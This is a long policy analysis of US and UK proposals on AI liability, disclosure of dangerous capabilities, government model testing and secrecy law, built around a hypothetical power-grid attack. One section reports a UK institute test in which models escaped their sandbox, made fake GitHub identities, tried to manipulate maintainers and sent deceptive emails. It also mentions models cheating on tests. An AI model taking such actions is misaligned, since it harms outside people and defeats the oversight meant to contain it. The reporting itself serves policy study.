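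The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to stop a model. It could seek one only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

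Anthropic had reason to want that last restriction. In June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said limiting such powers might make sense if one did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

He still considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced that summer. CFO Dive reported that the bill would let the Commerce Department itself suspend a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four events that qualify require no harm.

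Under Anthropic's draft, the power-grid result would probably become public eventually, at least in outline, because the developer would have to test for hacking abilities and publish a report on the model at release. An evaluator might tell the Commerce Department sooner, but only after deciding that the danger was imminent, which is hard to argue about an unreleased model. If the evaluator's next review was four months away, the utilities could go unwarned for those four months too.

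The strongest objections concerned preemption. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and critical incident reports. It is unclear whether the override would extend to SB 53's confidential summaries of internal risks, which might contain the power-grid finding.

In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of giving up important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. He suspected the company was more afraid of the government's power over Anthropic than worried about its ability to control the whole industry.

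Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a starting point for discussion and left out some things the company wanted. In his statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino says the draft preserves state common law on liability. The families could therefore still bring a negligence claim.

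Cimino also promised that Anthropic would revise the preemption language to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026) reported the planned changes on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft.

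### Proposals that would make lawsuits easier

Other proposals would make developers pay for more of the harm their AI systems cause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has written a model bill based on strict liability, so victims would only have to show that the AI system caused the harm.

Strict liability could also make a company less afraid to report a danger. The families could win without proving that the developer knew about the risk, so the power-grid report would help their case less.

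In the earlier example, the penalty is 40 and the damages are 60. Suppose that under strict liability the families have a 50% chance of winning whether or not the company reports, so expected damages are 30 either way. If the company stays silent, it also faces a 20% chance of the penalty, which raises its expected cost to 38. If it reports and has immunity from the penalty, its expected cost is 30. Immunity from the penalty is now enough to make reporting worthwhile, and the families keep their claims. This result depends on the families being able to trace the blackout to the model without the company's report.

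The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable if their failure to take reasonable care caused harm, including emotional distress. This would give the families a federal claim. But they would have to prove carelessness, so the developer would have as much reason as before to avoid creating damaging evidence. In October 2026, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

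Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a more direct way for the government to learn of dangerous capabilities. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of advanced models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. Developers would have to provide detailed information on request, and could be fined $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying. The power-grid developer would find it hard to withhold its result from officials if it wanted to release the model.

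Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that both Hawley bills would divert time and money from keeping the United States ahead in AI. Ball similarly criticized the testing bill in the magazine, calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". His certification plan would avoid that veto because participation would be voluntary, but a company with an alarming result could decline to participate.

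### A safety document is not a finding

The main proposals differ both in what they would reveal about the power-grid attack and in how they would treat its victims. The table assumes that the developer releases the model and an attacker later uses it to cause the blackout.

| Proposal | Would the government learn of the finding? | Would the public? | Could the families sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 plan | Only if the developer joined and chose to share it | Not necessarily | Probably, unless the protection covered tort claims |
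| RISE Act | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Perhaps from the company's report or a federal test | Perhaps a redacted summary at release | Yes, unless the attack was very large and mostly autonomous; even then, if the developer was reckless |
| Ball's certification plan | Only if the certification rules required it | Only if the rules required it | Probably not |
| California SB 813, as signed | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
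| Anthropic's draft | Probably at release; earlier if an evaluator found an imminent risk | Probably a redacted summary at release | Yes |
| AI LEAD Act | Perhaps through a lawsuit | Perhaps through a lawsuit | Yes, if they could prove carelessness |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Probably, before release | Unclear | Yes |

The RISE Act and SB 3444 reward companies for publishing general safety documents. These documents let outsiders criticise a company's methods, and a company that breaks its published promises can lose its protection. But utilities cannot learn from these documents what to repair, because a safety protocol may explain that a company tests its models for hacking abilities and describe who reviews the results without revealing that a recent model took over a set of circuit breakers.

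Legislators may prefer these conditions because courts can easily check whether a company published a document, but would find it much harder to establish that the company disclosed everything important it knew. Relying on published documents also means that officials don't have to receive and protect dangerous technical details.

If a company can earn a liability shield with a general safety document, it keeps that shield even if it hides a hazard. The shield may also make silence more attractive, since the company has less to fear from a later lawsuit.

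### Would these plans take AI out of ordinary law?

Zephyr Teachout objects in The Capitol Forum that AI companies are using warnings of catastrophe to get special treatment. She compares their demands with Section 230, the federal law that has protected internet platforms from many lawsuits for three decades. She argues that immunity could be worth trillions of dollars to AI companies and their investors, and that a new AI-only regulator would be easier for them to control than existing institutions.

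In her view, the threat of lawsuits already deters companies from building dangerous products, partly because investors avoid businesses with large potential liabilities. She also argues that lawsuits produce information. Liability made cars safer, and lawsuits accusing drugmakers of failing to warn patients forced the companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She would add new safety laws to this system and give victims and whistleblowers stronger rights to sue.

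Teachout's argument applies most clearly to Ball's plan and to SB 3444, which would block negligence claims over the worst disasters. It also applies to OpenAI's 2025 proposal if the liability protections extended to tort claims. It is weaker against SB 813, which barely limits lawsuits. Anthropic's draft keeps common-law claims but would remove some of the state rules and officials that Teachout relies on to protect the public if companies capture a federal regulator.

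Teachout is probably too confident about deterrence. Investors have kept funding AI companies that publicly warn of catastrophe, and drug lawsuits revealed hidden risks only after patients had suffered. Her proposal to strengthen whistleblower lawsuits would do more to reveal risks early, because an employee could come forward before anyone was hurt.

Supporters of federal rules reply that special treatment is common for dangerous technologies. Cimino pointed to nuclear power and high-risk medical devices, where federal safety rules displace some state law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed a jury to award punitive damages under state law over plutonium contamination, even though the federal government regulates nuclear safety. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's state-law claims that the device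 was unsafe. Under a federal AI law, the families' ability to sue may therefore depend on whether Congress states plainly that their claims survive.

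## What do governments publish from their tests of AI models?

The US government publishes very little of what it learns from testing American AI models. By May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations. CAISI and its predecessor had published at least five reports, three of them on Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute has published more about the leading American models, and the developers of those models have continued to give the institute access.

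### How a voluntary test works

A developer gives government testers access to a model, often before release. The testers look for dangerous abilities and tell the developer what they find. The developer can then strengthen the model's safeguards, and it still decides whether to release the model.

Developers frequently provide versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. A model that refuses to attack a power grid may still be able to do it, and officials need to know what would happen if a criminal got past the refusal.

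Even these versions may keep some safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that Chinese model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The testers measured the American models' abilities without the safeguards that developers add around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. But the models could still refuse because of their training, so their scores may understate what a determined attacker could get from them.

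Experts from other agencies may join CAISI's tests, so if the testers found the power-grid attack, the agencies that protect the grid could hear about it quickly. But if the developer's own staff found it, nothing in the official descriptions of the agreements clearly requires the company to tell CAISI. The company could hand over the model without mentioning the attack, and the testers might never think to test for it on a replica of a utility's control system.

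### Agreements that nobody outside can read

CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the institute's access to major new models before and after release, joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements.

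The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements to fit its own AI policy. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out that Congress had still not given CAISI a permanent legal basis by then. An administration could therefore change what the centre does or publishes without a new law.

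Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the agreements, and no copy obtained through a FOIA request seems to be public. The official announcements leave out who owns the results, how long the testers must keep them secret and whether a company can veto publication. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The May 2026 announcement says the new agreements support testing in classified environments.

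A FOIA request would probably have a better chance of obtaining the agreements than the test results. Details of an unreleased model are plainly confidential business information, but it is harder to see how a clause on who may publish results could be a trade secret.

### What CAISI has published

NIST's website has at least six reports in which CAISI or its predecessor evaluated a particular developer's models. The predecessor produced the two reports on American models jointly with its British counterpart in 2024.

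| Published | Model | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | United States |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | United States |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | China |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China |

Five of these were public when CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. This suggests it had published about one in eight, though the comparison is inexact because one report can cover several models, and CAISI may count repeated tests of the same model separately. The table leaves out CAISI's research posts, such as one on models that cheat on tests.

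Reports on Chinese models are easier to publish. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI tested it on its own servers without an agreement with the company. CAISI therefore had not promised to keep anything confidential. The reports also serve the administration's policy goal of showing that American models are ahead and that Chinese ones have security weaknesses.

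Readers can still learn something about American models from these reports. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, one test gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser and measured how powerful an attack the model could build from each. Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the possible steps, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Opus 4.8 38.1%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

The report on a Chinese model contains official evidence that American models were better at hacking. But it gives only a few scores for the American models and doesn't describe the most dangerous things they did. It also doesn't directly measure how much any of the models could help someone make a biological weapon.

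Some of CAISI's other findings have reached the public through the companies. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published blog posts about security improvements they had made after tests by CAISI and the British institute, according to NIST (2025). These posts show that the tests can lead to repairs. However, a company that reports on tests of its own models can choose which problems to include, and will probably prefer those it has already fixed.

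### The June order and the NSA

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that made the NSA, an intelligence agency, central to testing AI models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the models' hacking abilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

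The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for testing these models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval process.

Testers often keep their questions secret, because developers could otherwise train models on the answers. Classifying the whole process is more unusual. In *Noteworthy* (2026), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, James Sanders pointed out that evaluators routinely publish their methods and results, even when they test for hacking and other dangers. He argued that a secret process may give officials more freedom to choose which models to cover, but that it requires much more trust from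 the public.

His colleague Daniel Remler questioned why the NSA should make these decisions when CAISI had the experience. He also warned that giving the job to an intelligence agency might not reassure allies thinking of adopting American technology. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* adds that outsiders will find it hard to contest a decision if they cannot see how the agency reached it.

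The order covers only cyber capabilities. The power-grid model would probably fall within it if its hacking abilities were advanced enough, but a model that could help design a pathogen and was poor at hacking would not. The testing framework also applies only to models that a company plans to release, so the power-grid developer could skip the review if it used its model only inside the company. Sanders suggests that the order may therefore push companies towards more internal use.

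The order promises developers "appropriate" confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements, but it does not define these or specify who must stay silent. It creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. If an official leaked the power-grid finding, the developer would have to rely on any terms it had agreed with the government, or on other laws, such as the one that makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation.

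The order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. It does not give developers immunity.

### A reported halt and an unpublished framework

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and they acted amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report.

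Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), asking Cairncross and the White House's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd was responding to the same newspaper story, so his letter does not independently confirm that officials ordered a halt.

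If they did, the halt was short or incomplete. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, and NIST announced it on 17 July. In late November that report was still the news item on CAISI's page, which by then carried the centre's new name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This is consistent with an order to stop publishing reports on American models, but also with CAISI's earlier practice, since it appears to have published no full report on an American model since December 2024.

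Officials reviewed several American models during the summer. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the June suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, took the form of export controls, and that officials worked with the company on security before the models became available again. Officials also worked with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. No official report of the findings appears to be public.

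The White House then decided not to publish the testing framework itself. It said on 3 August that agencies had finished the framework on time, and it reviewed the framework with companies the next day. The June order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Only companies taking part would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

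Some of the terms have appeared in the press. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk, but officials had not clearly defined either condition, according to a person familiar with the briefing who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. The developer's own employees might have only limited access.

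Critics with different views of regulation disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" made in secret. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer models that seemed to have the government's approval.

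The secrecy also makes the framework less attractive to developers. If the power-grid developer was not at the briefing, it would have to approach the government to find out what confidentiality it would get, which a cautious lawyer would want to know beforehand.

### Britain's more open approach

Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, but it publishes some of its results and names the models. In 2026 these included Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. It published this result while Anthropic was still limiting the model to selected organisations.

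The institute has become more open over time. When it published results on five models in May 2024, it did not name them. That year it also said it would keep details of its methods confidential to stop developers from manipulating the tests, and would publish only selected results, with limits on proprietary and national security-sensitive information. People could therefore learn how often Mythos Preview succeeded in the simulated attack, but not everything they would need to repeat it.

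It has also published an account of a test that went wrong. In July 2026 its testers gave internet access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and turned off important safeguards against hacking. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate the people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails.

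The institute explained that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. Nolan reported on 6 August that the institute's researchers still did not fully understand why the models had turned from the test environment to real targets. The institute was building new network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

This disclosure was embarrassing for the institute as well as the two companies, because the institute's own controls had failed to contain the models. The institute still published it within about a month of the tests, faster than AI companies have disclosed some breakouts by their own models. In it, the institute did not say how many other results it has kept secret, or whether the companies can ask it to leave things out.

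### What the developer gets for giving access

Voluntary testing is a loose exchange that includes no known immunity. The developer gets confidentiality, free expert testing and perhaps some goodwill from officials, and the government gets to examine a model before most people can use it.

The repairs by OpenAI and Anthropic show that the expert testing is useful. It is probably most valuable where the government knows things that companies don't, as in the tests of models' nuclear-weapons knowledge done with the Energy Department.

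Goodwill is less dependable. Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI throughout 2026, but the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The agreement did not prevent the June restrictions on its models either. Caleb Withers of CNAS cited the Pentagon dispute as a reason developers will keep the government's "carrots and sticks" in mind, even though the framework is voluntary. Companies may therefore take part because they fear the consequences of refusing.

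Companies also take on some risk when they agree to a test. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials may ask more probing questions about how a company built and trained its model, and that hackers may target the sensitive information that builds up in federal systems. Companies also face legal risk, because a warning from CAISI about the breaker attack could help the families in court as much as the company's own test report could.

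Confidentiality also affects whether government testing would encourage developers to report their own findings. In the earlier example, immunity from the penalty was enough to get the company to report once the chance of discovery rose from 20% to 40%. But that calculation assumed discovery would lead to a penalty and damages. CAISI cannot fine anyone, and if it keeps the finding confidential, neither the families nor a regulator will act on it. The company's expected cost of staying silent then remains close to 20, even though officials know about the attack.

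### Does access depend on secrecy?

The main argument for confidentiality is that developers would otherwise refuse to take part in the tests. Rivals could learn from a detailed report what an unreleased model can do, and criminals could learn how to misuse it. Because the tests are voluntary, a company that expected the government to publish everything could put off testing until after release, when it would be too late to keep a dangerous model from the public.

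This is a good argument for keeping attack methods and the inner workings of models secret, but the British record makes it less convincing as a reason to withhold results altogether. After the institute published its findings on Mythos Preview, it was still able to test Mythos 5 with important safeguards turned off, which normally requires the developer's cooperation. Its results on GPT-6 Astra also came after it disclosed what GPT-5.6 Sol did on GitHub.

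The limited American experience is similar. The AI Safety Institute published its joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI later renegotiated their agreements instead of ending them.

These examples don't prove that a developer would accept publication of every result. The British institute chooses what to publish, and may avoid publishing findings that would drive a company away. Some results also help advertise a model, since a high score on a hacking test suggests that it is good at programming. The report on the 19 unauthorised actions is better evidence because it made nobody look good. But it is too early to know whether either company will restrict the institute's access in response.

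American officials may also have to offer more secrecy than British ones, because the US government has more power over the companies. It has already forced Anthropic to withdraw models, so a developer has more to fear from what American testers find. However, this fear is mostly about what officials will do with a finding, and they can act on it without making it public.

For the power-grid attack, delaying publication could meet much of the need for secrecy. CAISI could keep the finding confidential until utilities had repaired their breakers, then publish the model's name and how often it took over the replica, without the attack method. The developer might still object to the bad publicity, but OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted similar publicity from the British institute.

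## Can a government classify what a developer has discovered?

The US government usually cannot classify what a company discovers by itself. Its general power covers only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because a separate law makes some information about them secret even if a private person worked it out. A developer that wants a dangerous finding classified, or fears that it will be, therefore needs to know who produced the finding and for whom.

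### The general rule

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most American secrets, and no later order appears to have replaced it by December 2026. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, and the official must be able to describe how its release could damage national security.

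The power-grid finding easily meets the last two conditions. One category covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of infrastructure that matters to national security, and an official could readily describe the damage a blackout would cause. A finding that a model can help design a pathogen would probably fit the category for weapons of mass destruction. Whether the government can classify an AI developer's finding therefore usually depends on the government's connection to the information.

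Suppose first that the developer built the replica in its own laboratory, with its own money and its own model. The government does not own the result, and nobody produced it for the government. Officials can't establish control just by declaring that they want it, because the order defines control of information as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to it. Under the more explicit federal security rules for contractors, a contractor's independent work can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. The developer may therefore publish its finding or warn a utility, subject to other laws such as export controls.

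Sending a report to CAISI would not change this. Officials could classify a memo they wrote about the report, but the developer could still discuss what it already knew. Officials could also classify a collection of unclassified reports from several developers if it revealed something that no single report did. For example, five reports together might show that every leading model can defeat the same make of circuit breaker.

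Joint testing makes it harder to tell what the government can classify. The June 2026 order in the Federal Register lets agencies share their assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers "as appropriate". The government produces those assessments, so it can classify them. But suppose an NSA tester suggests a way into the replica based on secret intelligence, and the developer's engineer works out the remaining steps. Officials could classify whatever would reveal the tester's suggestion, while the engineer's contribution might remain unclassified. A dated record of what the company knew before the government's testers arrived would help separate the two.

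If the Energy Department instead paid the developer to run the test and deliver the results, officials could classify them because the company would have produced them for the government. A contractor that believes it has come across information that should be classified must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A government contract doesn't open all of a company's research to classification. For example, a developer that sells a chatbot to the Defense Department still owns the results of its separate safety tests, unless the contract says otherwise.

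### Secrecy to avoid embarrassment

Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of the law, inefficiency or administrative error, to restrain competition, or to spare a person, organisation or agency embarrassment. They therefore could not lawfully classify a report on an escaped model to keep the developer from looking careless, or to hide that CAISI had missed the problem in its own tests.

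The ban depends on the official's purpose, which outsiders can rarely prove. A report on the power-grid test might contain both a working attack and an email in which a manager told the testers to stop looking. An official could truthfully say that the report was classified because of the attack, and the email would be kept secret too. The order partly deals with this by requiring agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, to put the classified material in a separate annex. The attack steps could go in the annex, leaving the email and the dates unclassified.

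People with authorised access are expected to challenge a classification they believe is wrong, even if they work outside the agency, and agencies must protect them from retribution. They can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. A journalist can ask for a declassification review or sue under FOIA, but has to argue about a document that only the government has read.

Under the order, the official must also set a date or event for declassification, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with exceptions for things such as key weapon designs. Ten years is a long time in AI, where a model can be obsolete within one. For the breaker attack, a more sensible end point would be when the utilities finish their repairs.

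### Nuclear secrets that nobody had to classify

The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because a new idea that fits the definition is restricted without an official having to classify it. The act makes no exception for private research.

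In 2001 the Energy Department used this power to classify parts of SILEX, a privately developed process for enriching uranium with lasers.

Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* considers how the act might apply to AI. It is a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone about to break the law. If a model gave a user instructions for a nuclear bomb, its developer might be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had assembled them from public sources.

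When a company runs a model on its own servers, only the output might be secret, because the company can filter what users see. Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model could itself be born secret if users could retrieve weapons information from it. The developer would then commit the offence by releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and could never undo the release.

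Their reading could discourage developers from warning candidly about nuclear risk. Companies often warn that future models could help people build weapons, and Zhang and Henderson think prosecutors could use those warnings to show that a company had reason to expect harm. A candid warning could increase a company's legal exposure, much as the power-grid report could help the families in court. But this is a theory about a 1954 law that no court appears to have applied to an AI model. A chatbot that explains declassified physics to a student would not meet the definition in any case.

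### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced together his account from public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government conceded that much of the information was public, but argued that explaining certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. A federal district judge in Wisconsin agreed and issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked publication while the case continued.

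The case is the best support for the idea that the government can silence someone who worked out a secret independently, but a district court's decision does not bind other judges. A newspaper soon published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

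The outcome also shows a practical weakness of injunctions, since this one restrained a single magazine while others could still read the same sources. AI makes that weakness worse. If one company's model can piece the information together without a persistent journalist, a rival's model may do the same a few months later.

None of this would help officials who wanted to classify the power-grid attack, because the act covers only nuclear information. Congress has passed no equivalent for hacking or biology.

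### How Anthropic and the government tested for nuclear knowledge

To check whether its model can reveal nuclear weapons secrets, an AI company needs help from people who know those secrets, but they aren't allowed to tell the company what they know.

Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

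After a year of tests, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, a program that automatically labels conversations as concerning or benign.

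Testing the classifier raised the secrecy problem again, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic its users' privacy, so they used invented conversations. The NNSA supplied examples, Anthropic used them to generate test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

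The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The clean record on benign prompts is limited evidence because the sample was small. Together, the three percentages imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were concerning and only around 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have roughly a one-in-eleven chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Real users ask far more harmless questions about nuclear topics than dangerous ones, so even with a small error rate, most flagged conversations could be harmless.

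When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real conversations, it raised some false alarms, flagging people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who were deliberately asking dangerous questions and did not know it was running. Anthropic published no error rates for real use.

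The company published its general method and offered to share it with other developers through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Neither the list of warning signs nor the findings about Claude's knowledge appear to be public. The public can therefore see that the classifier matches the NNSA's labels, but not how dangerous the model would have been without it.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. The *Progressive* case suggests that this doesn't follow, because Morland had no access to classified documents and still assembled something the government considered secret. But Khlaaf has identified the main gap in the public evidence, since only the classified results could show whether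 a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet was able to do the same.

The project is still a useful example for other dangers because the government turned secret knowledge into a less sensitive product that a company could use on ordinary systems. For the power grid, officials might keep the breaker attack secret but give every developer a list of signs that someone is preparing one.

### Secrecy orders on patents

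The government can also use the patent system to impose secrecy on private inventors. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it may block publication of a patent application if it considers publication detrimental to national security. The Patent Office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not disclose the invention. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, has pointed out that this power extends to inventions the government neither owns nor controls.

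The Patent Office screens applications for sensitive subjects, then refers some to defence and security agencies, which can ask for a secrecy order. An order lasts a year, but officials can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who wilfully discloses the invention in violation of the order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

Secrecy orders are rare. About 50 of the 600,000 patent applications filed each year receive one, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted more in fiscal year 2017, when officials issued 132 new orders and lifted 28. Because officials keep renewing old orders, the total in effect has grown from 5,241 in 2011 to 5,784 in 2017 and 6,543 in 2025. The 2025 total comes from *Your patent sucks*, a video about patents, not directly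 from the Patent Office.

Most orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop. "John Doe" orders, which cover private inventions in which the government has no property interest, are the most relevant to an AI company. The government issued 39 new John Doe orders in 2017 and 18 in 2025, according to the same two sources.

Unlike the general classification order, the act provides for compensation. Once the Patent Office says it would otherwise grant the patent, the inventor can claim for losses caused by the secrecy and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The loss is likely to be hard to prove, because the inventor has to show what customers would have paid for something that nobody was allowed to sell.

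The act would rarely affect a dangerous-capability report. A secrecy order requires a patent application, and the power-grid developer has no reason to patent an attack against circuit breakers. It might want to patent a new training method that happened to produce the ability, but it could avoid a secrecy order by keeping the method a trade secret, which many AI companies would probably prefer anyway.

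### A proposal to classify AI research

Congress could extend the nuclear approach to AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how it might do so and whether the courts would allow it. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control. Mark and Scher worry that a scientific advance could help many people build dangerous systems, even if the government controlled the release of finished models.

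Under such a scheme, certain agencies could classify kinds of AI research, including work done in universities and companies. Researchers could publish only what the government had declassified. Anyone who published anything else would face penalties like those for leaking other secrets.

Mark and Scher conclude that the president could not create this system alone. Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance, and no current law gives any agency that permission for AI research. Congress would also have to exempt the agency from some ordinary procedures, because getting a single new form for collecting information approved can take up to 208 days, and the definition of dangerous research might be out of date by then.

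The harder obstacle is the First Amendment. An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. In the leading case, in 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. His was only one of several opinions, but Mark and Scher treat his words as the test that a ban on AI research would have to pass.

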